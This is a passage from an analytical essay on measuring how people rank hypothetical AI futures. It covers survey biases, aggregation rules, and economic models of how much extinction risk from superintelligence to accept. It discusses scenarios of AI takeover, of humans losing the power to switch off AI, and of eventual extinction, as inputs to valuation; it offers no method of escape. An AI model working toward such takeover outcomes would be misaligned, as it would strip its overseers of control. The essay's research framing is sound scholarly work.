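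The researcher should ask evaluators what matters before showing them any worlds, since people can easily adjust their principles to fit an answer they have already given. The researcher then varies one detail that the evaluator said should not matter and keeps everything else the same. Both versions can go to the same person, or each can go to one of two randomly formed groups. With groups, nobody remembers an earlier answer, but the result shows only that some members are biased, not which ones. In either case, a bias shifts answers consistently in one direction, which distinguishes it from the random contradictions of a noisy evaluator.

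The test helps answer a question that Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study left open, namely whether people's answers are biased when they haven't been reminded of long-term consequences. In the study, such a reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. If an evaluator says beforehand that future generations matter and then changes her answer after the reminder, she left them out the first time, so her first answer was biased. An evaluator who cares only about the people who die should give the same answer with or without the reminder.

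The test can't detect a value that someone holds sincerely but others find repellent. A man who believes his compatriots' lives are worth more than other people's, and says so, will pass it. Philosophers can argue with him, but the survey has recorded his view correctly.

### Personal stakes and convenient beliefs

Evaluators have something to gain or lose from the futures they judge. A 30-year-old has more years to gain from World A's medicine than an 80-year-old does. An illustrator may have lost work to AI, and an engineer at an AI company may own shares in it.

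There is little direct evidence on how such stakes affect rankings. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that older people were less inclined to expect extinction from AI, but the oldest group seemed the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Neither result is about how good any future would be, and people of different ages differ in many ways besides what they stand to gain. The later discussion of economic models covers how age affects the amount of risk a person gains from accepting.

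A researcher can detect an evaluator's personal stake by checking whether her answer changes when her own place in the scenario does. Worlds A to F share a history up to 2050. Suppose the researcher moves the split to 2200, when the engineer will be dead and her shares will be worth nothing to her. If she then favors World A over World B by less, her own prospects probably influenced her first answer. She may reply that she holds a person-affecting view, on which only people alive now count. The researcher can then leave the split at 2050 and ask her to suppose she will die in 2049. Her answer should hardly change, because this removes only one life out of eight billion.

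People can also hold beliefs because they are convenient. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) describes six experiments on how people judge robots that look and behave exactly like humans. In the last one, participants who learned that the robots were dying in dangerous working conditions were less willing to grant that the robots could understand they were being harmed, and less concerned about them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to research on meat in which people rated kangaroos as less able to suffer when a label called them food animals. Someone who relies on AI systems all day has a similar motive to believe that the systems can't suffer, and that belief would make World F look less bad.

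*The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes a temptation in the other direction, which would lead evaluators to rank World D higher. People who feel torn about the risks of AI may find relief in thinking that humans are cruel and irrational, so replacing them would be no great loss. This is a hypothesis about why such ideas spread, and an evaluator may favour World D for better reasons.

The researcher can look for motivated judgements of either kind by varying how likely a world seems. Half of the evaluators read an argument that World D is almost inevitable, and the other half read an argument that it is very unlikely. All of them then rate how good it would be. If the first group rates it higher, some of its members are doing so because they expect it to happen.

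### Is it a bias to favour humans?

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that 296 Americans favoured a human over a chimpanzee in all four dilemmas they were given, whatever the mental abilities of the two. AI models aren't neutral either. Most of the models in the study scored lower than people on a speciesism questionnaire. But when choosing whom to save from a sinking boat, they nearly always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, more consistently than adults or children did.

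With robots, people seem to deny the mental abilities themselves. De Freitas and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a woman and told some of them that she was an advanced robot working in a pharmacy. Participants rated her from 0 to 10 on having consciousness and a soul, and the average was 8.6 when she was presented as a human and 1.7 when she was presented as a robot. The gap was nearly as large in another experiment, where the researchers also told participants that such robots would be indistinguishable from humans in every way.

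De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities when it suits them. But a participant might sincerely believe that only living things can be conscious. In a further experiment, people who watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds rated the idea 6.4 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for people who watched the opposite argument. They were also more comfortable with robots working in shops. So at least part of the resistance depends on what people believe about robot minds, and many evaluators may not accept the stipulation that World D's AI systems are conscious.

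Even evaluators who accept the stipulation may prefer a human future, and philosophers disagree over whether that preference is a bias. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that Peter Singer defined speciesism as a prejudice in favour of one's own species and against others. Only a minority of ethicists, including Bernard Williams and Shelly Kagan, have explicitly defended some version of it.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out Williams's defence of favouring humans. Williams argues that the universe has no point of view from which humans, or anything else, are important, but humans matter more to us. Critics want to replace species membership with a better criterion, such as sentience or rationality. But if those properties count because we value them, being human can count for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, the critics have brought back the cosmic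 point of view. Williams also imagines aliens who are smarter and better than us and conclude that the universe would improve without us. He thinks people could intelligibly resist them out of loyalty to humanity, much as a group might defend its culture. This example is close to a choice between World A and World D.

Julian Savulescu objects that racists could say the same, dropping their false claims about intelligence and simply declaring that race matters to them. The critics also don't have to believe in a cosmic order to think that suffering is bad. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people think. Racists usually offer justifications, which are false, whereas most people's concern for humans is at least as basic as anything they could cite to support it. This makes the attitude deep, but prejudices can be deep too, and Williams himself accepted that the difference doesn't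 settle the matter. Grau claims only that being human can count for something, and leaves open how much.

A survey also can't settle whether partiality to humans is an error, so the researcher shouldn't subtract it as if it were. But she can find out whether each evaluator endorses it. Worlds A and D are a poor pair for this because everyone dies in World D. She could instead ask about a distant planet that is home to ten billion humans in one world and ten billion conscious AI systems in the other, with equally good lives and no effect on Earth. An evaluator who says that only experiences matter but prefers the world with humans is biased by her own standard. If she says that humanity matters in itself, her preference reflects a value and belongs in her ranking.

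Bias toward a nation is easier to test, because fewer people will defend it. The researcher can write two versions of World A with equally good results for everyone, one in which American institutions became the model for world government and one in which Chinese institutions did.

### Attachment to the present

World B has an advantage over the others because evaluators already live in something like it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of the customers with reliable service and 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service chose to keep what they had. Only 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

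According to Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, a sign of status quo bias is that we would lose our preference for an option if we learned that it wasn't the status quo. An evaluator knows that she lives in the present, but the researcher can ask her to suppose that humanity has lived in World A for centuries and is deciding whether to move to World B. If she prefers B from her actual position but A under that supposition, she favors whichever world is already in place.

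Nebel argues that this isn't always a mistake, because it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. An evaluator might want today's languages and cities to continue even if World A would have better ones. If she endorses that reason, her preference for World B reflects a value, like loyalty to humans.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test puts the burden of proof on people who like things as they are. Suppose an evaluator thinks that raising some quantity, such as the length of human life, would make the world worse. If she also thinks that lowering it would make the world worse, she believes that its present value is better than anything nearby. Only a few points on a curve are peaks, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one, and she needs to explain why we are. In 2004 the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed many doubts about longer lives but said that it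 wouldn't want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord think it owed its readers such an explanation. An evaluator who marks World A down for its long lives owes one too.

There can be good reasons to prefer things as they are. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes and vehicles for no obvious benefit. The burden of making a change can outweigh its benefits, or the change can risk disaster. But these reasons are much weaker when someone is comparing complete worlds. A difficult transition of a few decades is a tiny part of a million years. The description also specifies how things turn out, so the chance of a worse outcome is no reason to rate World A lower.

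The double reversal test takes account of such costs and risks. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence, but they suggest using the test for healthy lifespan too. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by ten years, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly offset the loss. Most people would want the treatment. Decades later the pollution clears, and people will live ten years longer than they do today unless someone intervenes. If it would be absurd to shorten their lives to today's length, then the longer lives are better, and there is a strong case for the treatment even without the pollution.

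Both tests work best for small changes in a single quantity. Bostrom and Ord say the verdict becomes less definite as the change gets larger, because a wide range is more likely to contain a peak. Worlds A and B differ in many ways, so a researcher should test one feature at a time. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof it imposes.

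### Scale, vivid detail and opinions formed on the spot

The public's answers change surprisingly little as populations grow. This could be a bias, or it could reflect a bounded standard of value. To find out, the researcher might ask one group to rate a version of World F that lasts a thousand years and another to rate the usual million-year version. If the average ratings match, she can show both versions side by side to a third group. People who put a ceiling on the badness of suffering may still rate them equally, but those who would otherwise overlook duration will now say that the longer one is far worse.

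Quick reactions may be part of the problem. *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (Warren, 2019) reports that participants in Schubert and colleagues' study who were better at overriding gut instinct were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This could mean that thinking harder leads people to consider the long term, but people who do well on tests of this ability may also have different values.

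Vivid detail can distort a comparison by making one side easier to imagine. Bostrom and Ord suggest that people may picture the possible harms of raising human intelligence more vividly than the benefits, which would add to their dislike of losses. Evaluators show this bias when their rating changes in response to a detail that adds almost nothing. World F already contains billions of people in severe pain. If a paragraph about one of them, a man who can no longer lift his daughter, makes the rating much worse, the evaluator had not fully considered the suffering of the billions. The researcher can cut such details or give every world the same amount of them.

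Many people first think about these questions when they take a survey, and Rethink Priorities worried that its respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions". In its poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll earlier that year. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, offered fewer answer choices and had a smaller sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, firm opinions would be unlikely to change so much in a few months.

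Opinions formed on the spot tend not to last, so the researcher can repeat some questions a few weeks later to see which answers change. She should also ask how much each person had thought about the subject before. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that many surveys assume people are familiar with AI without measuring it. If rewording a question mostly affects people who had never considered the subject, she should treat their answers with the most caution.

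### Correcting for order and wording

Order is the easiest of these influences to remove. The researcher divides the evaluators at random into two groups and shows World A first to one group and second to the other. Suppose 70% choose World A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The balanced figure is the average, and the order effect is half the difference:

(70% + 50%) / 2 = 60%

(70% − 50%) / 2 = 10 points either way

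If the groups differ in size, she should average the two percentages instead of pooling the answers. For example, if 80% of the evaluators had seen World A first, the pooled figure would be 66%.

She also needs enough people to rule out chance. With 500 in each group, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 50, the margin is about 19 points, so the order might have had almost no effect.

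The 60% also depends on an assumption. One explanation of these results is that 50% of the evaluators always choose World A, 30% always choose the other world, and 20% choose whichever comes first. The balanced figure splits that 20% equally between the two worlds. If those 20% have no real preference, reporting all three numbers is more informative. Among the evaluators who do have a preference, 62.5% choose World A (50 out of every 80). To identify the people who follow the order, the researcher has to show everyone both orders, some time apart.

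Wording can matter even more than order. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as resulting in 400 deaths, only 22% chose it over the same gamble.

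For future worlds, the researcher might tell half of the evaluators that a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and the other half that 20% survive. If their answers differ, she can reword the question to say that eight people in every ten die and two survive, instead of averaging the results. She can't remove the effect of order this way, because one world has to come first. She should also check that evaluators agree the two wordings are equivalent. "Humans can never take power back" and "humans never again have the burden of governing" describe the same fact about World C, but the second also implies that governing is a burden.

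### Judging without knowing your place

Moving the date of the split removes one kind of personal stake. The philosopher John Rawls proposed removing nearly all such stakes by imagining people choosing without knowing their own talents or circumstances. An evaluator can try a similar question: "Suppose you will live one life in this world, picked at random from all the conscious lives in it, human or AI. Which world would you choose?"

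This question brings in its own standard of value. If the evaluator is certain to be someone, she will look at the average life, so she will prefer a world of a thousand blissful people to one of ten billion who are almost as happy. She can't compare World E with the others, because it contains nobody she could be. One solution is to include a chance of never existing. To compare ten billion humans with twenty billion AI systems, she can imagine drawing one of twenty billion lottery tickets, half of which are blank in the human world, where a blank means she never exists. But this favours large populations, as the total view does. She should use whichever version fits the standard she already holds.

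Nebel also points out that a procedure removing all knowledge of the status quo will remove any preference for it, whether or not that preference was irrational. Similarly, asking an evaluator to choose as if she might turn out to be an AI system removes her loyalty to humans without showing that the loyalty was irrational. If her answer changes, the researcher still has to ask her why, and which answer she stands by.

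### Asking again after deliberation

Giving people time and arguments might improve hasty answers, but it might also just persuade them of whatever they hear. The closest evidence comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, though it concerns how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counterarguments.

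In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The average rose from about 51% to 57%. People who had heard only a little about the subject shifted the most, with 60% raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

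Confidence also rose, but that doesn't show the later answers were better. Only one side had a speaker, and people may have felt pressure to report more worry after his talk.

A fairer study would give evaluators the best arguments for several standards of value, in different orders, before they rank the worlds. Some might hear the case for the total view first, and others the case for the person-affecting view. If evaluators who strongly disagreed at first move towards the same ranking and still hold it a month later, deliberation has probably corrected some bias. If each group adopts the last view it heard, the researcher has found another order effect.

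### Who gets asked

Before the Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate was near 50%. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5%. This gap shows how much a result can depend on who answers. Both figures are estimates of likelihood, so they don't show that the audience thought extinction would be worse than the researchers did.

Some of the gap probably comes from how and when the questions were asked. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded, offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later. But their respondents were also self-selected, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Researchers are self-selected too, because people who expect a technology to kill everyone are less likely to make a career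 of building it. Values may affect career choice in the same way, so someone who longs for World A might join an AI company.

Surveys of the public often have weak samples as well. Dreksler and colleagues examined 112 studies of opinion about AI and found that 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

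Researchers can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. Suppose half of the population is under 50, but 80% of the respondents are. If 70% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones prefer World A to World B, the raw figure for World A is 64%. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match the population, lowers it to 55%. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate version of this method. It used a statistical model to estimate how each type of person would answer, then weighted each type by its share of the population.

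Reweighting corrects only for traits that the researcher has measured. If she reweighted the Harvard audience by age, she would have the right mix of ages, but everyone in the sample would still be someone who went to that talk. No survey can sample most of those with a stake in the answer, because the future inhabitants of World A and the AI systems of World D don't exist yet.

### Combining evaluators who disagree

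Evaluators will still disagree after their biases are removed, so the researcher has to decide how to report the disagreement. Reweighting is the right method if she wants to know what the adults of some country think. It does not help her decide how much specialists should count, because they are a tiny part of any population. Reporting each group separately avoids that decision and lets readers see where the public, AI engineers and safety researchers differ, but someone who has to choose a policy may need a single ranking.

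Averaging the evaluators' ratings gives each world a single score, but it can hide disagreement. If everyone rates World B at 50, while half of the evaluators rate World D at 90 and the other half rate it at 10, both worlds average 50 even though the evaluators are sharply divided over World D.

This problem is harder to notice when a researcher pools everyone's choices and fits a Bradley-Terry model, because the result looks like a measurement. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this method treats conflicts of value as noise around a single shared opinion. Given enough data and no restrictions on the scores, it ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen rival.

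Suppose 55% of evaluators care about welfare and self-government, regardless of who has them, and rank three worlds D, B, C from best to worst. The other 45% put human survival first and rank them B, C, D.

| World | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Preferred to D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 100% | 45% | 72.5% |
| D | 55% | 55% | – | 55% |
| C | 0% | – | 45% | 22.5% |

World B comes first, although 55% of people prefer World D to it. World D would have won if the researcher had left out World C. Everyone ranks World C below World B, so including it raises World B's score. A copy of World B with slightly worse weather would have had the same effect. Halpern and colleagues warn about such near-copies in chatbot training, where many of the answers that people compare are rewordings of one another. Surveys of future worlds have the same problem if they include five versions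 of a pleasant human future and only one of World D.

The Borda count tends to favour options that few people strongly object to, which may be a sensible compromise for a decision made on everyone's behalf. But the researcher should then say that she has chosen a compromise rule, not that evaluators think World B is best. She can also publish the two rankings with the share of people who gave each, so that readers can apply a different rule.

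## Deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept

The values an evaluator assigns to Worlds A, B and E on a common scale also determine how much risk of extinction she should accept to reach World A. By the standard gamble formula, the highest acceptable risk is the difference in value between A and B divided by the difference between A and E.

With the invented figures used earlier for the standards of value, this limit is 99% on the total view, 96% if only people alive now count, and 94% on the bounded view. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, World B is worse than World E, so any risk is acceptable.

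The limits are so high because those figures give World A a hundred times as much happiness as World B. If World B had 500 units of happiness instead of 10, the limit on the total view would fall to 50%. On the bounded view, no risk would be acceptable, because World B would be almost at the ceiling for happiness and has slightly less suffering than World A. The limit therefore depends mainly on how much better World A is than World B, which two groups of researchers have tried to calculate.

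### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because refusing to build it doesn't keep anyone safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

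In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If building superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

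(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. On a scale where World A is 100 and World E is 0, the model rates World B at only 3.

The limit is lower if the medical benefits are modest. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

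### What each assumption does to the timing

In the simplest model, people choose between building AI now and never building it. In practice they could wait while researchers make AI safer, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. But one person in 40 in the model dies during each year of waiting.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting for the first year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points while 2.5% of people die, so waiting is worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

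*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *s* is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a tenth each year). Here *p*\* is 19%, which the world reaches after about nine years.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the wait. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, people should wait less than two years, because most of it would soon be gone. If research removed only 1% each year, they should launch immediately despite the 50% risk, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety.

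The next table adds three more assumptions to the example with 10% progress, one after another, using the formulas in the paper's appendices.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| + later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
| + life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| + extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

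Discounting lengthens the best delay because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and so count for little. A better life after success shortens it, because each year of delay is a year without that life. But even if life after success were infinitely good, the best delay would still be 3.6 years, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

To account for the diminishing value of extra years of life, Bostrom raises the discounted, quality-adjusted total of a person's years to the power 0.74. If we ignore discounting and quality, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a longer life only if the longer life lasted at least 102 years. The exponent comes from studies in health economics, which typically find values between 0.65 and 0.85. In the simplest model, it lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe only from 97% to 93%.

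In a more detailed version, safety progress speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The fastest progress lasts weeks or months, until the easy problems run out. In many cases the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause also gives time for testing. In one model, the decision maker initially treats seven levels of risk as equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. A system with risk *p* fails each test with probability *p*. If she could test it immediately, a single pass would lower her average estimate to about 20%, so she should decide when to launch as the results come in instead of fixing a date in advance.

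Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by becoming permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Age and priority to the worst off

The best time to launch differs between people. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, someone who expects to live another five years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live another 70 should want to wait about 14 years. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

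A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off will therefore tend to favour an earlier launch. But this depends on who counts as worst off. One could argue that the young are worse off than the old because they have had less life so far. Bostrom answers with a case of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose, which would let whoever receives it live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because she has lived less.

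Another view is that years after about 70 add little to a life. This would lengthen the wait considerably, because the old would have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose the years that matter most. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. Even now, many old people value more time. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

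### Objections to the model

Many readers objected that the paper leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people care about the far future. He thinks leaving them out lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the implications of one moral view, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first. In an online discussion, Bostrom replied that he does not accept the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that it helps to work out the implications of one part at a time.

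That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the result changes quickly when the calculation gives weight to future people. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example above, that assumption would extend the wait from about nine years to almost twenty and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

If only humanity's survival matters, the relevant danger of waiting is the yearly chance that something else causes extinction, not the yearly death rate of individuals. Suppose this chance is 0.1%. Using it as *m*₀ in the formula and setting *m*₁ to zero lowers the acceptable risk to just under 1%. The wait is then about 38 years.

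People alive now may also care about more than how long they live. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom cares about later generations, and many people seem to want humanity to continue for its own sake. Haggstrom also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

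Other commenters asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence, such as better medicine or preserving brains until someone can revive them. If ordinary research had a 30% chance of giving people 1,400 years anyway, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 448 years, and the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 68%. Bostrom models a sudden fall in death rates and finds that it lengthens the best pause, though usually not dramatically. In the online discussion, he agreed that such advances would justify waiting longer, but he considered progress in longevity medicine slow and noted that very few people sign up for brain preservation. The paper gives no probability for a breakthrough, and the 97% limit depends heavily on that probability being small.

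The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Suppose World A is worth 100, World B 50 and World E 0, so the limit is 50%. Now suppose one failure in twenty leads to World F, worth −900, instead of World E. The average failure is then worth −45, and the limit falls to 34%.

Averages also don't show who gains. Bostrom suggests that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would then be worthwhile, because the average of 42 years per person is more than the 40 they would otherwise have left. A less extreme worry is that expensive treatments might reach only a minority, while everyone else shares the risk without living longer. Bostrom discusses how age and poverty affect the best timing, but he sets aside most questions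 about who would receive the benefits.

Someone could accept all the arithmetic and still object that nobody may take this gamble on behalf of everyone else. A heart patient decides whether to risk her own life in surgery, but whoever launches superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

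### What extra consumption is worth

Economists have mostly asked how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times what people consume in it. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which makes consumption 55 times as high but carries a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, she should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. She eventually stops because, as people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more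 to lose by dying.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, develop this approach further by allowing extinction to come long after AI takes over, for example because its goals gradually stop matching human needs. Their planner compares a world without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI runs the economy and consumption grows by as much as 40% a year. Their main example uses 30%. The value of consumption *C* at any moment is

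*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

The number *θ* determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When *θ* is greater than 1, value has a ceiling. At 1.5, each fourfold increase in consumption halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. Extinction has a value of zero, the same as living at the minimum consumption level of 1.

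The middle column of the table below shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| *θ* | Limit in the paper | Limit if today's consumption is 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of *θ* above 1 the most realistic and use 1.5 for their main results. They conclude that the planner should generally avoid developing such AI unless it is almost completely safe. With *θ* at 1.5, she would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising with consumption, she would never accept it.

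The very low limits also depend on the assumed ratio of today's consumption to the minimum. The published results imply a ratio of about 47,000, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar. At *θ* = 1.5, people today then already have 99.5% of the value that any amount of consumption could give them, so AI can hardly improve their lives. The last column of the table shows the limits when today's consumption is 100 times the minimum. The limit for *θ* = 1.5 rises to about 6%, which is more than twenty times as high but still far below Bostrom's.

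Growiec and Prettner, like Jones in 2025, ask how much people should pay to reduce the risk. With *θ* at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption recovers to its old level in about seven years. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were never to build the AI. These choices are consistent, because a gamble can be worth taking and still be worth making safer. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner argue that current spending on AI safety is far too low.

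### Why the models disagree

World B rates 3 out of 100 in Bostrom's simplest model, while Growiec and Prettner's main result implies a rating of 99.7. Some of this gap comes from what each model counts as a loss. In Bostrom's model, everyone alive today dies within decades unless AI prevents it, and people born later get no weight. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, the planner values humanity's consumption for as long as humanity exists. Ordinary deaths don't count as a loss in this model because a new generation replaces each one that dies.

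The models also differ in the benefits of success, since people mainly gain years of life in Bostrom's and consumption in Growiec and Prettner's. A person can't easily enjoy a thousand times as much food or housing, but she could enjoy a good year in her second century as much as one in her first. Jones also considers an AI that reduces ordinary mortality, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the risk worth taking. Growiec and Prettner discuss cures too, but they expect little benefit because they treat cures as a way to reduce the chance of extinction from other causes, which is already small.

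How fast the benefits lose value matters just as much. Bostrom's limit is high partly because his exponent of 0.74 makes extra years lose value slowly. With an exponent of 0.1, his limit in the simplest model would fall to 30%. If the next 40 years gave people half the maximum value that any number of years could give, the limit could never exceed 50%. In the economic model, the limit rises when extra consumption loses value more slowly, reaching 45% at *θ* = 1.

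Little evidence supports either figure at this scale. The health studies asked about lives of ordinary length, and estimates of *θ* come from ordinary economic behaviour, so neither shows what a person would gain from her thousandth year or from being a thousand times richer. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that applying a standard measure of risk aversion to extinction is untested. Both 97% and 0.28% therefore depend on particular assumptions, and an evaluator should check whether she accepts them before using either number.

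### Putting the gamble to people

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or company heads will decide whether to take the gamble, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to accept existential risk. It would help to know what everyone else would accept, but no published survey seems to have asked a representative sample about such a gamble with stated odds. One website invites visitors to vote on building a superintelligence with a 90% chance of bringing utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. A visitor who votes yes rates World B below 90, if she pictures utopia as World A and extinction as World E.

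The closest result comes from a poll on an effective altruism forum about the lowest probability of doom that would make it unacceptable to develop AI with human-level abilities. The median answer was 1%, but only about half a dozen people responded.

The questions in larger surveys don't include odds of catastrophe. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, only 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad idea. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. These adults might still accept some risk, even though their answer taken literally allows none, because few people who want proof that a medicine is safe insist on zero risk.

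We can't tell how much risk people would accept from their opposition to building superintelligence. A majority in the Blue Rose poll would press a button to stop AI from advancing, but some of them might accept a 10% risk and believe the real one is 40%. Others might not want World A even without any risk. Only 51% of respondents in *my hobby running deranged surveys* favoured a world without scarcity.

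A better survey would first ask which of Worlds A and B is better, and offer the gamble only to people who choose A. It could also separate the two benefits that the models treat so differently, by offering one group a gamble on 1,400 healthy years at today's living standards and another group a gamble on enormous wealth with a normal lifespan. If the first group accepted a much higher risk of extinction than the second, this would support Bostrom's assumption that extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

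## From a ranking of worlds to priorities

People who set priorities choose between actions. They can value each one with the rule from the first section, by multiplying the change the action makes in each world's probability by that world's value and adding up the results.

The simplest kind of action moves some probability from one world to another. Its gain is the probability moved times the difference in value between the two worlds. An ordinal ranking gives the sign of that difference but not its size, so it can't show which of two beneficial actions does more good.

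### Two actions compared

Suppose action X moves one percentage point of probability from World E to World B. It might be a treaty that stops a company from building a superintelligence that would have killed everyone. Action Y moves one percentage point from World C to World A, perhaps through research that lets people keep the power to switch off their AI systems. With the invented values used earlier for the standards of value, the gains are:

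| Standard | X (from E to B) | Y (from C to A) |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.06 | 4.15 |
| Suffering × 100 | −3.9 | 19 |
| People alive now | 0.4 | 4 |

On total welfare, for example, X gains 0.01 × (6 − 0) = 0.06 and Y gains 0.01 × (995 − 580) = 4.15. The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row.

In the total-welfare ranking, each action moves probability up one place, X from fifth to fourth and Y from third to second. Y is still worth 69 times as much as X, because the gap between Worlds C and A is much larger than that between Worlds E and B.

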